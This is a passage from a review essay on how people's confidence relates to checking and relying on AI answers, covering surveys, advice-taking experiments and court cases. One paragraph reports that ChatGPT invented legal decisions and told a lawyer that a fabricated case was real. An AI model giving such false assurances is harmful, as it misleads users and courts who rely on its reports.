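This result is not evidence for or against Lee and colleagues' findings. Akgun and Toker merged the three confidence ratings into one score, so opposite associations could cancel out. If a worker in Lee and colleagues' survey gave one point more on all three ratings, the coefficients would add up to 0.26 + 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.12, an odds ratio of about 0.89. The merged score could therefore show almost no association even if every one of Lee and colleagues' associations also held among students.

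The studies also measure different outcomes. Akgun and Toker's yes-or-no question doesn't separate people who check regularly from people who checked once, which makes any link between confidence and checking harder to find.

Akgun and Toker also measured how credible students found AI as a source of knowledge, a belief close to general trust. It had no detectable correlation with critical thinking (0.027). On this point their survey agrees with the survey of knowledge workers, which found no detectable correlation between general trust and critical thinking.

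Akgun and Toker's chain calls for some caution. They first dropped every factor that had no significant correlation with critical thinking, then fitted the model to data from the same 891 students, which favours associations that happened to be strong in this sample. They also assumed, as they acknowledge, that confidence comes before experience. The reverse is at least as plausible, since people tend to gain confidence with a tool by using it. Confidence was associated with experience mainly among students who rated their own thinking ability low, and the association was stronger in Türkiye than in the United States.

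Bu and Li (2026), in *Trust calibration and perceived developmental gains in university students' collaboration*, began with interviews, used them to write a 22-item questionnaire, and gave it to 642 students. They asked about four things:

- support from teachers, peers and university rules on the use of AI
- trust calibration, which they define as judging when to rely on AI, when to doubt it and when to verify
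- active management of the exchange, such as refining prompts, checking sources and rewriting
- what students felt they had gained, such as better judgment of information

Students who reported more support also reported better-calibrated trust, and those with better-calibrated trust reported managing their exchanges with AI more actively. Active management had the strongest association with perceived gains. Support had no significant direct link with perceived gains, only an indirect one through calibrated trust and active management. Bu and Li interpret these results to mean that frequent use is not enough, and that students benefit when guidance helps them judge when to trust AI and they act on that judgment.

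This is compatible with Lee and colleagues, who also found that judgments about particular tasks matter where general trust does not. But Bu and Li didn't measure whether students believed they could check an answer. They also didn't measure actual trust calibration, because their ratings, like Rehman's scale, leave out how reliable the AI was. The link between calibration and active management may also come partly from overlap between the questions, since a student who says she knows when to verify probably won't say a few items later that she never does. Bu and Li call the outcome *perceived* gains and don't claim to have proved that ability improved.

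### Records of what people do

The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.

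People very rarely opened the sources beneath the summaries, but this doesn't show that they accepted 99 percent of them unchecked. Someone who wants to know when a film came out may recognise the date or not care if it is a year off, and someone who disbelieves the summary may search again. The difference between 8 and 15 percent may also partly reflect the types of question people asked, because Google shows summaries for some types more than others. Pew did not record whether each summary was right, so we can't tell from its data how often a click would have exposed an error.

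For its *AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of skilled use in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. Most users refined their requests over several turns, but only a minority questioned Claude's reasoning or checked its facts. When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a working program, users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or question its reasoning (by 3.1 points) than in other conversations.

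A polished product may discourage doubt. It may also lead people to check outside the chat, by running a program or comparing a report with the data. The woman with the painkiller who phones her pharmacist would appear in Anthropic's records as a user who never checked. Anthropic's figures therefore set a lower limit on checking, and the true rate could be much higher.

Court records show errors that got past the user. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. He told the court he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the High Court in London considered in June 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his own client, who had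 used AI tools and was fully confident that the material was genuine.

Lawyers know how to look up a case, and it usually takes minutes, so inability to check probably does not explain most of these failures. The two cases suggest that the cause was instead confidence in the AI, and in the second also confidence in another person's work. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute in California, the retired judge handling the matter found a brief persuasive enough to look up some of the decisions it cited. He discovered that they did not exist, without any special knowledge of how the brief had been written.

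Such cases can't show how common the problem is, because they include only invented citations that a lawyer missed and someone else caught. No court counts the filings in which a lawyer found the false citation in time. It is also unusually easy to prove that a citation was invented. When an AI subtly misreads a real case, the error is harder to spot and less likely to lead to a published rebuke.

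Records of this kind rarely include how confident people were that they could check an answer. Pew's records show that a person didn't click a link, but not whether she felt unable to judge the source, trusted the summary or had lost interest. Lawyers explain their use of AI to a judge after the event, when they have a strong reason to claim they didn't know what it can do. A researcher could measure confidence directly by asking volunteers to share their browsing records and, before a sample of their searches, to rate how well they could check the answer.

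### What correlations can show

The evidence linking confidence in checking AI answers to careful use is mainly Lee and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.36, a correlation with several possible causes.

Confidence may lead people to check, as Bandura's theory predicts, but checking may also build confidence through mastery experience. The negative link between checking and confidence in the AI could also run in the other direction, with people losing confidence in the AI because checking reveals its mistakes. Lee and colleagues collected all the ratings at one time and state that their analysis does not establish causes.

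Expertise could also make people both more confident and more likely to check. Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and confidence has no effect on checking. Eighty of the experts are confident, and 80 percent of experts check, whether or not they are confident. Twenty of the novices are confident, and 20 percent of novices check, again whether or not they are confident. Among the 100 confident people, 64 experts and 4 novices check, or 68 percent. Among the 100 others, 16 experts and 16 novices check, or 32 percent. A survey that didn't measure expertise would find that confident people check more than twice as often, but a campaign to raise confidence would not change how often people check. Lee and colleagues' model includes task self-confidence, which may partly stand in for expertise, but they note that self-confidence need not match real skill.

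In all these surveys, the same people rated their own confidence and reported their own behaviour, and some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This may show up in Akgun and Toker's data, where students who said that the AI's draft had shaped and limited their work were also more likely to say that they had transformed it with their own ideas (a correlation of 0.49 between the two factors). Akgun and Toker take this to mean that some students engage more with the draft, but a habit of agreeing with statements would produce the same pattern.

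That habit can't explain Lee and colleagues' results on its own. People who rate everything highly would report both high confidence in the AI and a lot of critical thinking, but in the survey, people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Self-image is harder to rule out. Someone who sees herself as a careful professional may report that she judges AI output well, doubts the AI and thinks critically about its output. Those answers would be consistent with each other and with the published coefficients, whatever she actually did with the output.

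Researchers could reduce these doubts by following the same people for some weeks, asking them to rate their confidence before each answer appears and logging what they do next. If a person's confidence tended to rise before their checking did, and not the other way round, reverse causation would be less likely. Learning the subject might still have made the person both more confident and more careful. To rule that out, researchers would have to change people's confidence without changing their knowledge.

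## Experiments on self-confidence and the use of AI advice

Like surveys, most experiments on AI advice don't try to change people's confidence. They improve on surveys because the researcher knows which AI answers are right and records which ones people accept. But nearly all of them measure task self-confidence, a person's belief that she can do the task herself, not her belief that she can check the AI's answers.

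### The judge-advisor design

The standard method comes from research on how people take advice from one another. A judge-advisor experiment has four steps:

1. The participant (the "judge") answers a question alone.
2. She rates how confident she is in that answer.
3. She sees an answer from the "advisor", in this case an AI.
4. She gives a final answer, which may repeat the first one or differ from it.

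As in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the participant's first answer lets the researcher attribute any change in the answer to the advice. The participant rates her confidence before she sees the AI's answer, so the advice can't have influenced the rating.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

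Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

In one experiment from *谁更听信AI?* ("Who Listens More to AI?"), 196 participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and then received advice from a human or an AI. Someone who first guesses 70 kg, receives an estimate of 80 kg from the AI and settles on 74 kg has moved 4 kg of the 10 kg toward the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4.

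People who feel sure of their first answer are more likely to keep it. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before they saw the AI's answer. They adopted that answer 81.8 percent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9 percent of the time when it was highest. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but a different task gave a similar result. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, participants judged the direction of moving dots and then saw the answer of a human or machine partner. Their confidence was a better predictor of whether they changed their minds than the difficulty of the question or whether their first answer was right. People seem to act on how sure they feel, so the quality of their decisions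 depends a lot on how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

Asking for a first answer can also make people more resistant to advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports an experiment in which participants compared faces. Those who had answered first felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake, but switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one left them no more confident than making a mistake did. The paper attributes this to people's scepticism of advice that contradicts a judgment they have already made. Someone who asks a chatbot before forming a view has no such judgment to defend, so these experiments may overestimate how much people resist AI in everyday use.

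The design works best with yes/no questions. Two answers either match or don't, one of them is right whenever they differ, and a switch is easy to record. Planning a dinner party is harder to study this way. Participants would have to write a whole plan before seeing the AI's, which takes time and makes them think of steps they might otherwise have taken from the AI. Any two plans differ somewhere, so a difference no longer signals a mistake. A participant might copy six of the AI's ten steps, reword two and add one of her own, and the researcher would have to decide how much she had relied on the AI. There may also be more than one good plan.

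### Chess puzzles with a changing AI

In an early experiment, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. According to the description of their data (*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, 2022), 100 participants each solved 30 chess puzzles after three practice puzzles. For each puzzle they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned how good that move was. They then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. For some participants the AI's suggestions were 80 percent accurate at first and 20 percent accurate later, and for the others the reverse.

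Participants often blamed themselves for poor results caused by the AI's bad advice. This created what Chong and colleagues call a vicious cycle. A player who follows a bad suggestion and loses a piece may conclude that she is weak at chess, and so follow the next bad suggestion too.

The result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' survey of knowledge workers, in which confidence in the AI had the strongest association with critical thinking. But the survey relied on people's own reports of how they had thought, while the chess experiment recorded whether participants accepted a move. The AI's accuracy also changed sharply during the experiment, so participants' opinions of it may often have been out of date.

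The same research group got a different result with another task, so the chess result is not a general rule about people and AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes an experiment in which participants designed trusses (frameworks of bars that carry a load). Both kinds of confidence affected whether participants accepted the AI's suggestions, but in opposite directions.

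Participants in the chess experiment rated their confidence after learning how the last puzzle had gone, so the ratings couldn't measure how sure they were of their next move. A strong player may feel confident in general and still not know what to do in a particular position.

### Four combinations of confidence and correctness

In their first study, Ma and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each of their answers before showing them the AI's. The 94 participants, all living in the United States, predicted from 20 profiles whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave eight facts, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants rated their confidence on a slider from 50 to 100 percent, because anyone less than 50 percent confident in a yes/no answer should choose the other one.

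The AI was a simple logistic regression model, which was right about 15 of the 20 people. Fifty participants also saw how confident the AI was in each prediction. Ma and colleagues had chosen the profiles so that this confidence was well calibrated. The AI's confidence averaged 60 percent in ten cases, of which it got six right, and 90 percent in the other ten, of which it got nine right.

They sorted each first answer by whether the person was confident in it and whether it was right. The table gives the likely result of each combination when the AI disagrees, assuming people keep answers they feel sure of and give up the others.

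| Confidence in first answer | First answer | AI's answer | Likely response | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Right final answer |
| High | Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Underreliance |
| Low | Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |
| Low | Wrong | Right | Switches | Right final answer |

Overconfident people therefore rely on the AI too little, and underconfident people rely on it too much. A participant who is certain that no plumber earns more than $50,000 will ignore the AI when it correctly predicts that one does. Another may correctly guess that the plumber earns more, but trust her guess so little that she drops it when the AI predicts otherwise.

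The AI's stated confidence can make this worse. Ma and colleagues expected the hardest cases to be those in which the person and the AI both have the wrong level of confidence, for example when the person is right but unsure and the AI is wrong but highly confident.

Participants made more errors when their confidence didn't match their correctness. Those with a higher expected calibration error also showed more underreliance (rho = 0.404) and more overreliance (rho = 0.343). Rho is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same people, with 1 meaning identical order. With 94 participants, the true values could plausibly range from about 0.15 to 0.55.

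These results mainly confirm that people keep answers they feel sure of and change those they doubt. They don't show that better-calibrated confidence would prevent errors. People with this habit keep wrong answers they are confident in and give up right answers they doubt, so they will almost automatically make more errors when their confidence doesn't match their correctness.

The correlations could also reflect ability. Someone who is bad at guessing incomes gives more wrong first answers, which raises her calibration error unless she knows how bad she is. She also ends up with more wrong final answers, which are counted in the formulas for both overreliance and underreliance.

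Luck can have the same effect, because each person gave only 20 answers. Suppose someone's confidence is perfectly calibrated in the long run and her 20 answers fall evenly into five bins. Her measured calibration error would still average about 16 percentage points. An unlucky run of wrong first answers would raise it further and tend to raise both her overreliance and her underreliance. Comparing people who are equally accurate would reduce this problem. Ma and colleagues ran a stronger test in two later studies by trying to correct people's confidence.

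Participants who saw the AI's confidence showed less overreliance but more underreliance than those who did not, and they were no more accurate overall. Their confidence in themselves was no better calibrated either. They seem to have become more reluctant to follow the AI in general, whether its advice was right or wrong.

### Delegating a case without seeing the AI's answer

Spitzer and Holstein also used income predictions, but their participants never saw what the AI predicted. For each of 12 people, each of the 240 participants chose whether to make the prediction or leave it to the AI. The AI was a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, and it had been right 77 percent of the time on data held back for testing.

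Before starting, participants rated how capable they and the AI were at this kind of task. Then, for each person in the task, they answered "How well are you suited to solve this task?" and the same question about the AI, from 0 to 100 percent. Spitzer and Holstein divided the participants into four groups of 60. One group got no extra information, one saw how income varied with facts such as age and education, one saw how the AI's accuracy varied with those facts, and one saw both.

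Participants who rated their confidence higher in general also rated it higher for particular cases, by about 5.5 points on average for every 10-point difference in the general rating. None of the extra information detectably changed this relationship. Spitzer and Holstein describe general confidence as an anchor for later judgments. That may be right, but some participants may just be better at guessing incomes, and so have good reason to rate themselves highly both times. The experiment did not manipulate general confidence, so it can't separate the two explanations.

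People's ratings of the AI, by contrast, were higher for particular cases than in general, and how much higher depended on what they had seen.

| Extra information | Average rise in the rating of the AI |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 points |
| How income varies | 6.5 points |
| How the AI's accuracy varies | 3.0 points (not significant) |
| Both | 8.5 points |

Spitzer and Holstein call this rise "AI optimism" and conclude that performance information removes it if people see nothing else. This conclusion calls for caution because the fourth group saw the same performance information as the third, yet its ratings rose nearly as much as those of people who had seen no information. All participants also gave their general ratings after studying any information they received, so knowing how well the AI performed may have raised the third group's general ratings and reduced the later rise.

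It is also unclear whether the participants were too optimistic. The groups' average ratings of the AI for particular cases ranged from 68 to 75 percent, below its accuracy of 77 percent. If participants took "suited to solve this task" to mean "likely to be right", which is not quite the same, the rise brought their ratings closer to the AI's actual accuracy.

Beliefs had a much larger effect on delegation than on results. Spitzer and Holstein estimated how the log-odds of each outcome changed when a participant rated herself or the AI higher on a case than in general. These are the figures for the group with no extra information:

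| Rating higher than usual | Delegating to the AI | Ending with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Herself | −3.07 | −0.36 |
| The AI | +1.12 | +0.16 (not significant) |

Participants who felt unusually capable on a case were far more likely to keep it rather than delegate it, and slightly more likely to get a wrong answer. Extra information strengthened several links between beliefs and delegation but had no detectable effect on the links between beliefs and results.

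Spitzer and Holstein take this as evidence that people have poor intuitions about when to delegate. Part of the difference comes from the task itself, though, because the choice of whether to delegate affects the result only when either the participant or the AI would be right, but not both. If a participant were right 70 percent of the time and her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the choice would matter in only about 39 percent of cases. Still, the negative figure for results suggests that people kept some cases they should have delegated.

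### Who asked GPT-4 for a plan

Simple classifiers give one-word answers, so these experiments can't show how people treat a page of fluent text. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch studied how people use such text to plan events. In early 2024, 200 participants planned a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their ability to plan it and in the AI's information about it. They could then press a button to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. Everyone who asked about the same event in the same format saw the same text, so prompting skill made no difference.

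Participants asked for advice on 81 percent of the events, and 126 of the 200 asked every time. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI was associated with about five times the odds of asking, and the same rise in self-confidence with about a fifth of the odds.

In Colombatto and colleagues' task, confidence was related to whether participants asked for GPT-4's advice, but had little to do with how closely they followed it. The researchers measured reliance by how similar a participant's plan was to GPT-4's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants asked for advice, they submitted plans with a similarity above 0.8 in 53 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent when they declined it. Among those who asked, similarity was only 0.03 lower for each additional standard deviation of self-confidence, and 0.02 higher for the same increase in confidence in the AI. This leaves out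 everyone who declined, including many of the most self-confident participants.

Colombatto and colleagues also removed one important step from each of GPT-4's plans to see whether people would notice. The missing step appeared in 15.2 percent of the plans that participants wrote with advice, compared with 30.5 percent of those they wrote without advice. Neither kind of confidence was detectably related to whether participants included the step, but few did, which makes a relationship hard to find.

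People who asked for advice may have already known less about planning. A second experiment, with 300 participants, therefore randomly assigned who saw advice, and this time the AI's plans lacked three important steps. Participants who saw advice included 17.9 percent of the missing steps, and those who didn't included 24.7 percent. Seeing the AI's plan thus made people more likely to leave out the steps it lacked, but the gap was about half as large as in the first experiment.

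In this second experiment, more self-confident participants did better, identifying about five percentage points more of the missing steps for each standard deviation of self-confidence. This advantage did not detectably depend on whether they had GPT-4's plan to check. If it had come from checking the plan more carefully, it should have been largest when they had one, so the confident participants probably just knew more about organising events.

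The advice still helped overall. Plans written with it covered 55.5 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5 percent for plans written without it, but they shared the AI's gaps. These scores are somewhat uncertain because ChatGPT marked the plans. Missing steps are also especially hard to notice, and people might be better at catching invented facts.

### Confidence in doing and confidence in checking

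Spitzer and Holstein asked participants how well suited they were to solve the task, Ma and colleagues asked how sure they were of their own first answer, and Colombatto and colleagues asked how confident they were in planning the event. None of these experiments asked participants whether they could tell if the AI was right, so one could object that the results apply to a different belief.

For some tasks, confidence in doing the task is a reasonable substitute for confidence in checking the AI's answer, because checking involves much of the same work. The participants who guessed incomes with the logistic regression model could check its answer only against the eight facts they had already used, so checking meant doing the task again. Similarly, a chess player tests a suggested move by working out the likely replies, which is much of what she does when choosing her own.

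The objection is much stronger when people can look something up. The woman with the painkiller leaflet and her neighbour without one would score equally low on task self-confidence, but only she could readily ask the chatbot and still reject a wrong reply. The delegation experiment can't test this because its participants had no AI answer to check.

Colombatto and colleagues came a little closer with a third question in their first experiment: "How confident are you in working with GenAI systems on planning this event?" Working with an AI could include checking its output. But the answers correlated at 0.77 with confidence in the AI's information, so the researchers combined the two measures. Participants who think an AI is good at planning apparently also expect to work well with it. A question would probably have to mention errors to measure a separate belief.

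Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure people's confidence in their ability to check AI answers. A few measure a related kind of confidence, how sure people are after they have judged an AI's answer or text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, participants who read a language model's explanation were worse at detecting errors than those who worked from the full document, but they were no less confident.

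Similarly, participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* rated their confidence in their final decisions at about 5.8 out of 7 when the AI's advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant but far too small for anyone to use as a sign that a decision needs another look.

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants tried to pick the human-written text from each pair they saw. Some were told after each pair whether they had been right. When participants without this feedback were most certain, they were right less than half the time, while high confidence in the feedback group went with good results. Comparing only average confidence would have missed this difference, because the two groups' averages were nearly the same (4.2 and 4.3 out of 7). The experiment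 did not test whether participants could judge if a text was true, and a reader may recognise a chatbot's style without knowing whether its facts are correct.

All three experiments measured confidence after the judgment, when it could no longer influence whether the person checked. The pilot study in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* measured confidence in checking separately, but it was very small and did not manipulate that confidence. No published experiment from these two years appears to have raised or lowered people's confidence in checking while leaving their ability unchanged. It is therefore still unknown whether such a change would affect how often people check or how many errors they accept.

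Other research gives some reason to run such an experiment. In the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51 percent said they did so selectively and 11 percent said they never did. When people didn't verify, the usual reason appeared to be a lack of expertise in the subject, whereas people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues mostly mentioned low stakes, trust and speed. A lack of expertise could make people unable to check an answer, or it could just make them think they are unable to.

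Small changes to the planning experiment would be enough to investigate this. Before showing participants GPT-4's plan, the researcher could ask how likely they would be to notice a missing important step, then compare their forecasts with how many noticed it. She could also tell a randomly chosen half that a step was missing. If many of those people found it but few of the others did, the others had mostly been able to find it but had not looked for it.

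## Experiments on how AI answers change self-assessment

People's confidence can change while they use a chatbot, and if its answers make them more confident without making them better judges, they may check less than they should. They may become more confident that the finished work is right, that they could have done it unaided, or that they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Only the third is verification self-efficacy, and experiments on the effects of AI have mostly measured the first two.

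### Guessing a test score after using ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared beside a chat window with GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one prompt per problem. Before and after the task, they estimated how many problems they would solve with the AI, how many the AI would solve alone, and how many they would solve without it.

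| Problems solved, out of 20 | Guess before | Guess after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with GPT-4o | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| GPT-4o alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Participant without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | Not tested |

In an earlier study, 3,543 people solved the same problems without AI and averaged 9.45. GPT-4o therefore seems to have added about 3.5 points, and participants overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points too.

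Most of this overestimate existed before GPT-4o answered any problems. Participants expected to score about 16, and working through the test raised their guess by only half a point. They also overestimated GPT-4o from the start, and their estimate of it rose further. (The average estimates for GPT-4o alone are somewhat too high, because the spread of the answers shows that a few people entered impossible scores above 20.) Their guess about how they would do without AI hardly changed, so they did not come to think of themselves as better at logic. They probably overestimated their scores with AI because they overestimated the AI.

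### Comparing people with and without AI

Everyone in the first study used AI, so that study can't show whether AI caused the overestimate. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues had one group use GPT-4o and another work alone, and promised both groups a bonus for guessing their scores accurately.

| | With GPT-4o (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
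| Guessed score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People who used AI scored 3.6 points higher than people who worked alone and guessed their own scores to be 3.5 points higher, so both groups overestimated themselves by about the same amount. The groups may not be fully comparable, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work alone but only five of those recruited to use AI, mostly for finishing too quickly.

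The same overestimate could still harm checking more when people use AI. AI users got 6.7 answers wrong on average but believed they had got only 2.9 wrong. Those working alone got 10.3 wrong and believed they had got 6.4 wrong. An average AI user deciding whether to recheck her answers would therefore expect to find fewer than half of her actual errors.

The last row of the table shows how well people judged single answers. After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. AI users' confidence averaged 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones, which made it almost useless for finding errors. People working alone were less confident in both (78 and 73) but no better at telling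 them apart, so on this test people seem to have judged their answers about as poorly with AI as without it.

Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, and their actual scores were no higher. Self-rated skill at critically appraising AI was more weakly correlated with overestimation (0.10 and 0.14), and only the second figure was statistically significant. All these correlations are small, and they could arise because some participants tend to give themselves high ratings.

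### Confidence after advice and during writing

The event-planning experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* also measured confidence after the task. In the randomised second experiment, seeing GPT-4's plan raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

In the first experiment, people who declined advice ended up more confident in themselves than those who asked for it, even after adjusting for their initial confidence. This is probably because people who already knew how to give a dinner party were more likely to decline help, and their planning then went well.

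The rise in self-confidence may have been justified, because participants who saw GPT-4's plan wrote more complete plans overall. The question they answered, "How confident were you in planning this event?", doesn't specify whether to count the AI's help. Participants who counted it had some reason to feel more confident.

Colombatto and colleagues also argue that AI output disrupts people's insight into their own performance. In the first experiment, among participants who asked for advice, plans covered about two percentage points less of a model answer for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence. Among those who declined, plans covered about two points more, but that increase could easily be chance. A simpler explanation for the first result is that GPT-4's plans were long and detailed, so a confident person who shortened them or wrote her own would score lower even if she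 knew what she was doing.

In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 participants had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 in a chat panel next to the text. Before each new prompt, they rated their confidence that they could complete the essay on their own and their trust in the model to help. Self-confidence generally fell during the task, while trust generally rose.

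Participants who lost confidence were more likely to ask GPT-4.1 to edit their text directly. Those who lost confidence and later regained it more often asked for review and feedback. The study can't establish whether asking for edits lowered confidence or losing confidence led participants to ask for edits. It also had no group writing without AI, so some of the loss of confidence may have come from the difficulty of the essay or the approaching deadline. Giving the ratings may also have affected confidence, since about a fifth of participants said it was distracting or made them more mindful.

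The planning and writing studies seem to disagree about whether AI raises or lowers self-confidence, but the wording of their questions may explain much of the difference. Park and colleagues told people to leave out the AI's help when rating their confidence, while Colombatto and colleagues did not. A writer can be more confident in her essay because GPT-4.1 improved it, yet less confident that she could have written it herself. We can't infer from either belief whether she could spot a false claim in the text.

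### Why AI answers might mislead people about themselves

One proposed explanation, from *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), is that instant, fluent answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor their thinking, especially if they are novices. For example, a patient who struggles through a medicine leaflet notices that she doesn't understand it. If she reads a chatbot's clear paragraph instead, she may understand no more but fail to notice, because the paragraph is easy to read.

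Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in support of this idea. Longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. Koch thinks readers may also mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding. That is plausible, but the cited result is about confidence in the AI, so it doesn't test this.

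A second explanation is that agreeing with an AI takes almost no effort and produces no conflict that might make a person doubt, whereas disagreeing requires some answer of one's own. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, about three quarters of the 11,944 prompts were copies of all or most of the problem, and 59 percent of participants described relying heavily on GPT-4o without questioning it much. But these participants' self-assessments did not clearly differ from those of participants who described using it more cautiously, so easy agreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

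People may also credit themselves for the AI's work. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier studies in which looking things up on the internet inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge. Participants in the law-test study don't seem to have made this mistake, since their guesses about their unaided scores stayed the same.

AI help can make people overconfident or underconfident. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* describes a set of diagnostic tasks in which confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked without support. Those who handed over the judgment to AI became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgment became underconfident. Fluency, easy agreement and credit-taking should all raise confidence, so none of them readily explains the underconfidence.

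### How much students thought they relied on ChatGPT

A person who underestimates how much an AI influenced her answer may see no need to check what it told her. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tried to measure this underestimation among 342 students at a Chinese university. The students answered 24 multiple-choice questions about logic, data and the credibility of information. One third worked alone. The others gave a first answer, consulted ChatGPT (logged as GPT-5.4) for up to three turns and then gave a final answer. Before finalising, half of the ChatGPT users also had to state their own reason, identify which part of the explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and say what would make them reject the advice.

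Ren scored the gap between believed and observed reliance in four steps:

1. After each task, the student rated four statements from 1 to 7, such as "The AI advice influenced my final answer". The average is her perceived reliance.
2. The share of tasks on which her final answer matched ChatGPT's last recommendation is her behavioural reliance.
3. Both figures are converted into the number of standard deviations by which she is above or below the average student who used ChatGPT.
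4. The second converted figure is subtracted from the first. A negative result supposedly means that she relied on ChatGPT more than she realised.

For example, a student whose answers matched ChatGPT's more often than average by one standard deviation, but who reported average reliance, would have a gap of −1. Ren also ignored the sign and rescaled the gaps to run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the closest match between reported and measured reliance. On that scale, students who used ChatGPT freely averaged 0.41 and those who answered the reflection questions averaged 0.59. The average signed gaps were −0.22 and −0.02, respectively, and Ren concluded that students who used ChatGPT freely tended to underestimate their reliance.

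The scoring can't support that conclusion, because it only compares students with one another. If every student had rated her reliance two points lower, the gaps would not have changed. The two averages should also add up to zero, since the groups were the same size and Ren standardised the figures across both groups together, but they are −0.22 and −0.02.

Ren's measure of behavioural reliance also counts answers a student had already chosen before ChatGPT agreed with her. If she reports that ChatGPT had no influence, her score gets worse even though she may be right. Schemmer and colleagues' measures, which Ren could have used, avoid this problem.

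A more serious problem is that the published figures conflict. About two thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations were right. Students who used it freely reportedly accepted 62.4 percent of the wrong recommendations and matched 59 percent of all recommendations, so they must have accepted only about 57 percent of the right ones. At most 51 percent of their final answers could then have been right, but Ren reports 72.4 percent. At least one of these figures must be wrong or misdescribed, so I would treat all the study's results as tentative.

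Subject to that warning, the confidence ratings are similar to the law-test results. Students who used ChatGPT freely had an average final confidence of 76.1 out of 100 and an accuracy of 72.4 percent. Those who worked alone had an average final confidence of 68.4 and an accuracy of 65.8 percent. If we read the ratings as percentages, confidence exceeded accuracy by 3.7 points with ChatGPT and 2.6 points without it. Students who used ChatGPT were more confident in their final answers mostly because more of those answers were right.

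Ren also tested whether students credited themselves for right answers and blamed the AI or the task for wrong ones. After learning whether an answer was right, students rated how much the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. The score for this tendency averaged 0.42 points on the seven-point scale among students who used ChatGPT freely and 0.21 among those who reflected. But blaming ChatGPT can be fair, since the first group reportedly accepted more of its wrong advice (62.4 percent, compared with 39.7 percent) and so made more errors that came from ChatGPT.

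One of Ren's background measures, labelled AI literacy, comes unusually close to verification self-efficacy. Its six questions covered students' perceived ability to evaluate AI output and detect unsupported claims, and their understanding of AI's limits. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with about 19 percent lower odds of accepting a wrong recommendation. Ren didn't manipulate this belief, so students who rated themselves highly may simply have known more. Still, the result suggests that the questions used to measure AI literacy matter, since higher self-rated technical understanding was associated with less accurate self-assessment in the law-test studies.

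### Koch's argument about the Dunning-Kruger effect

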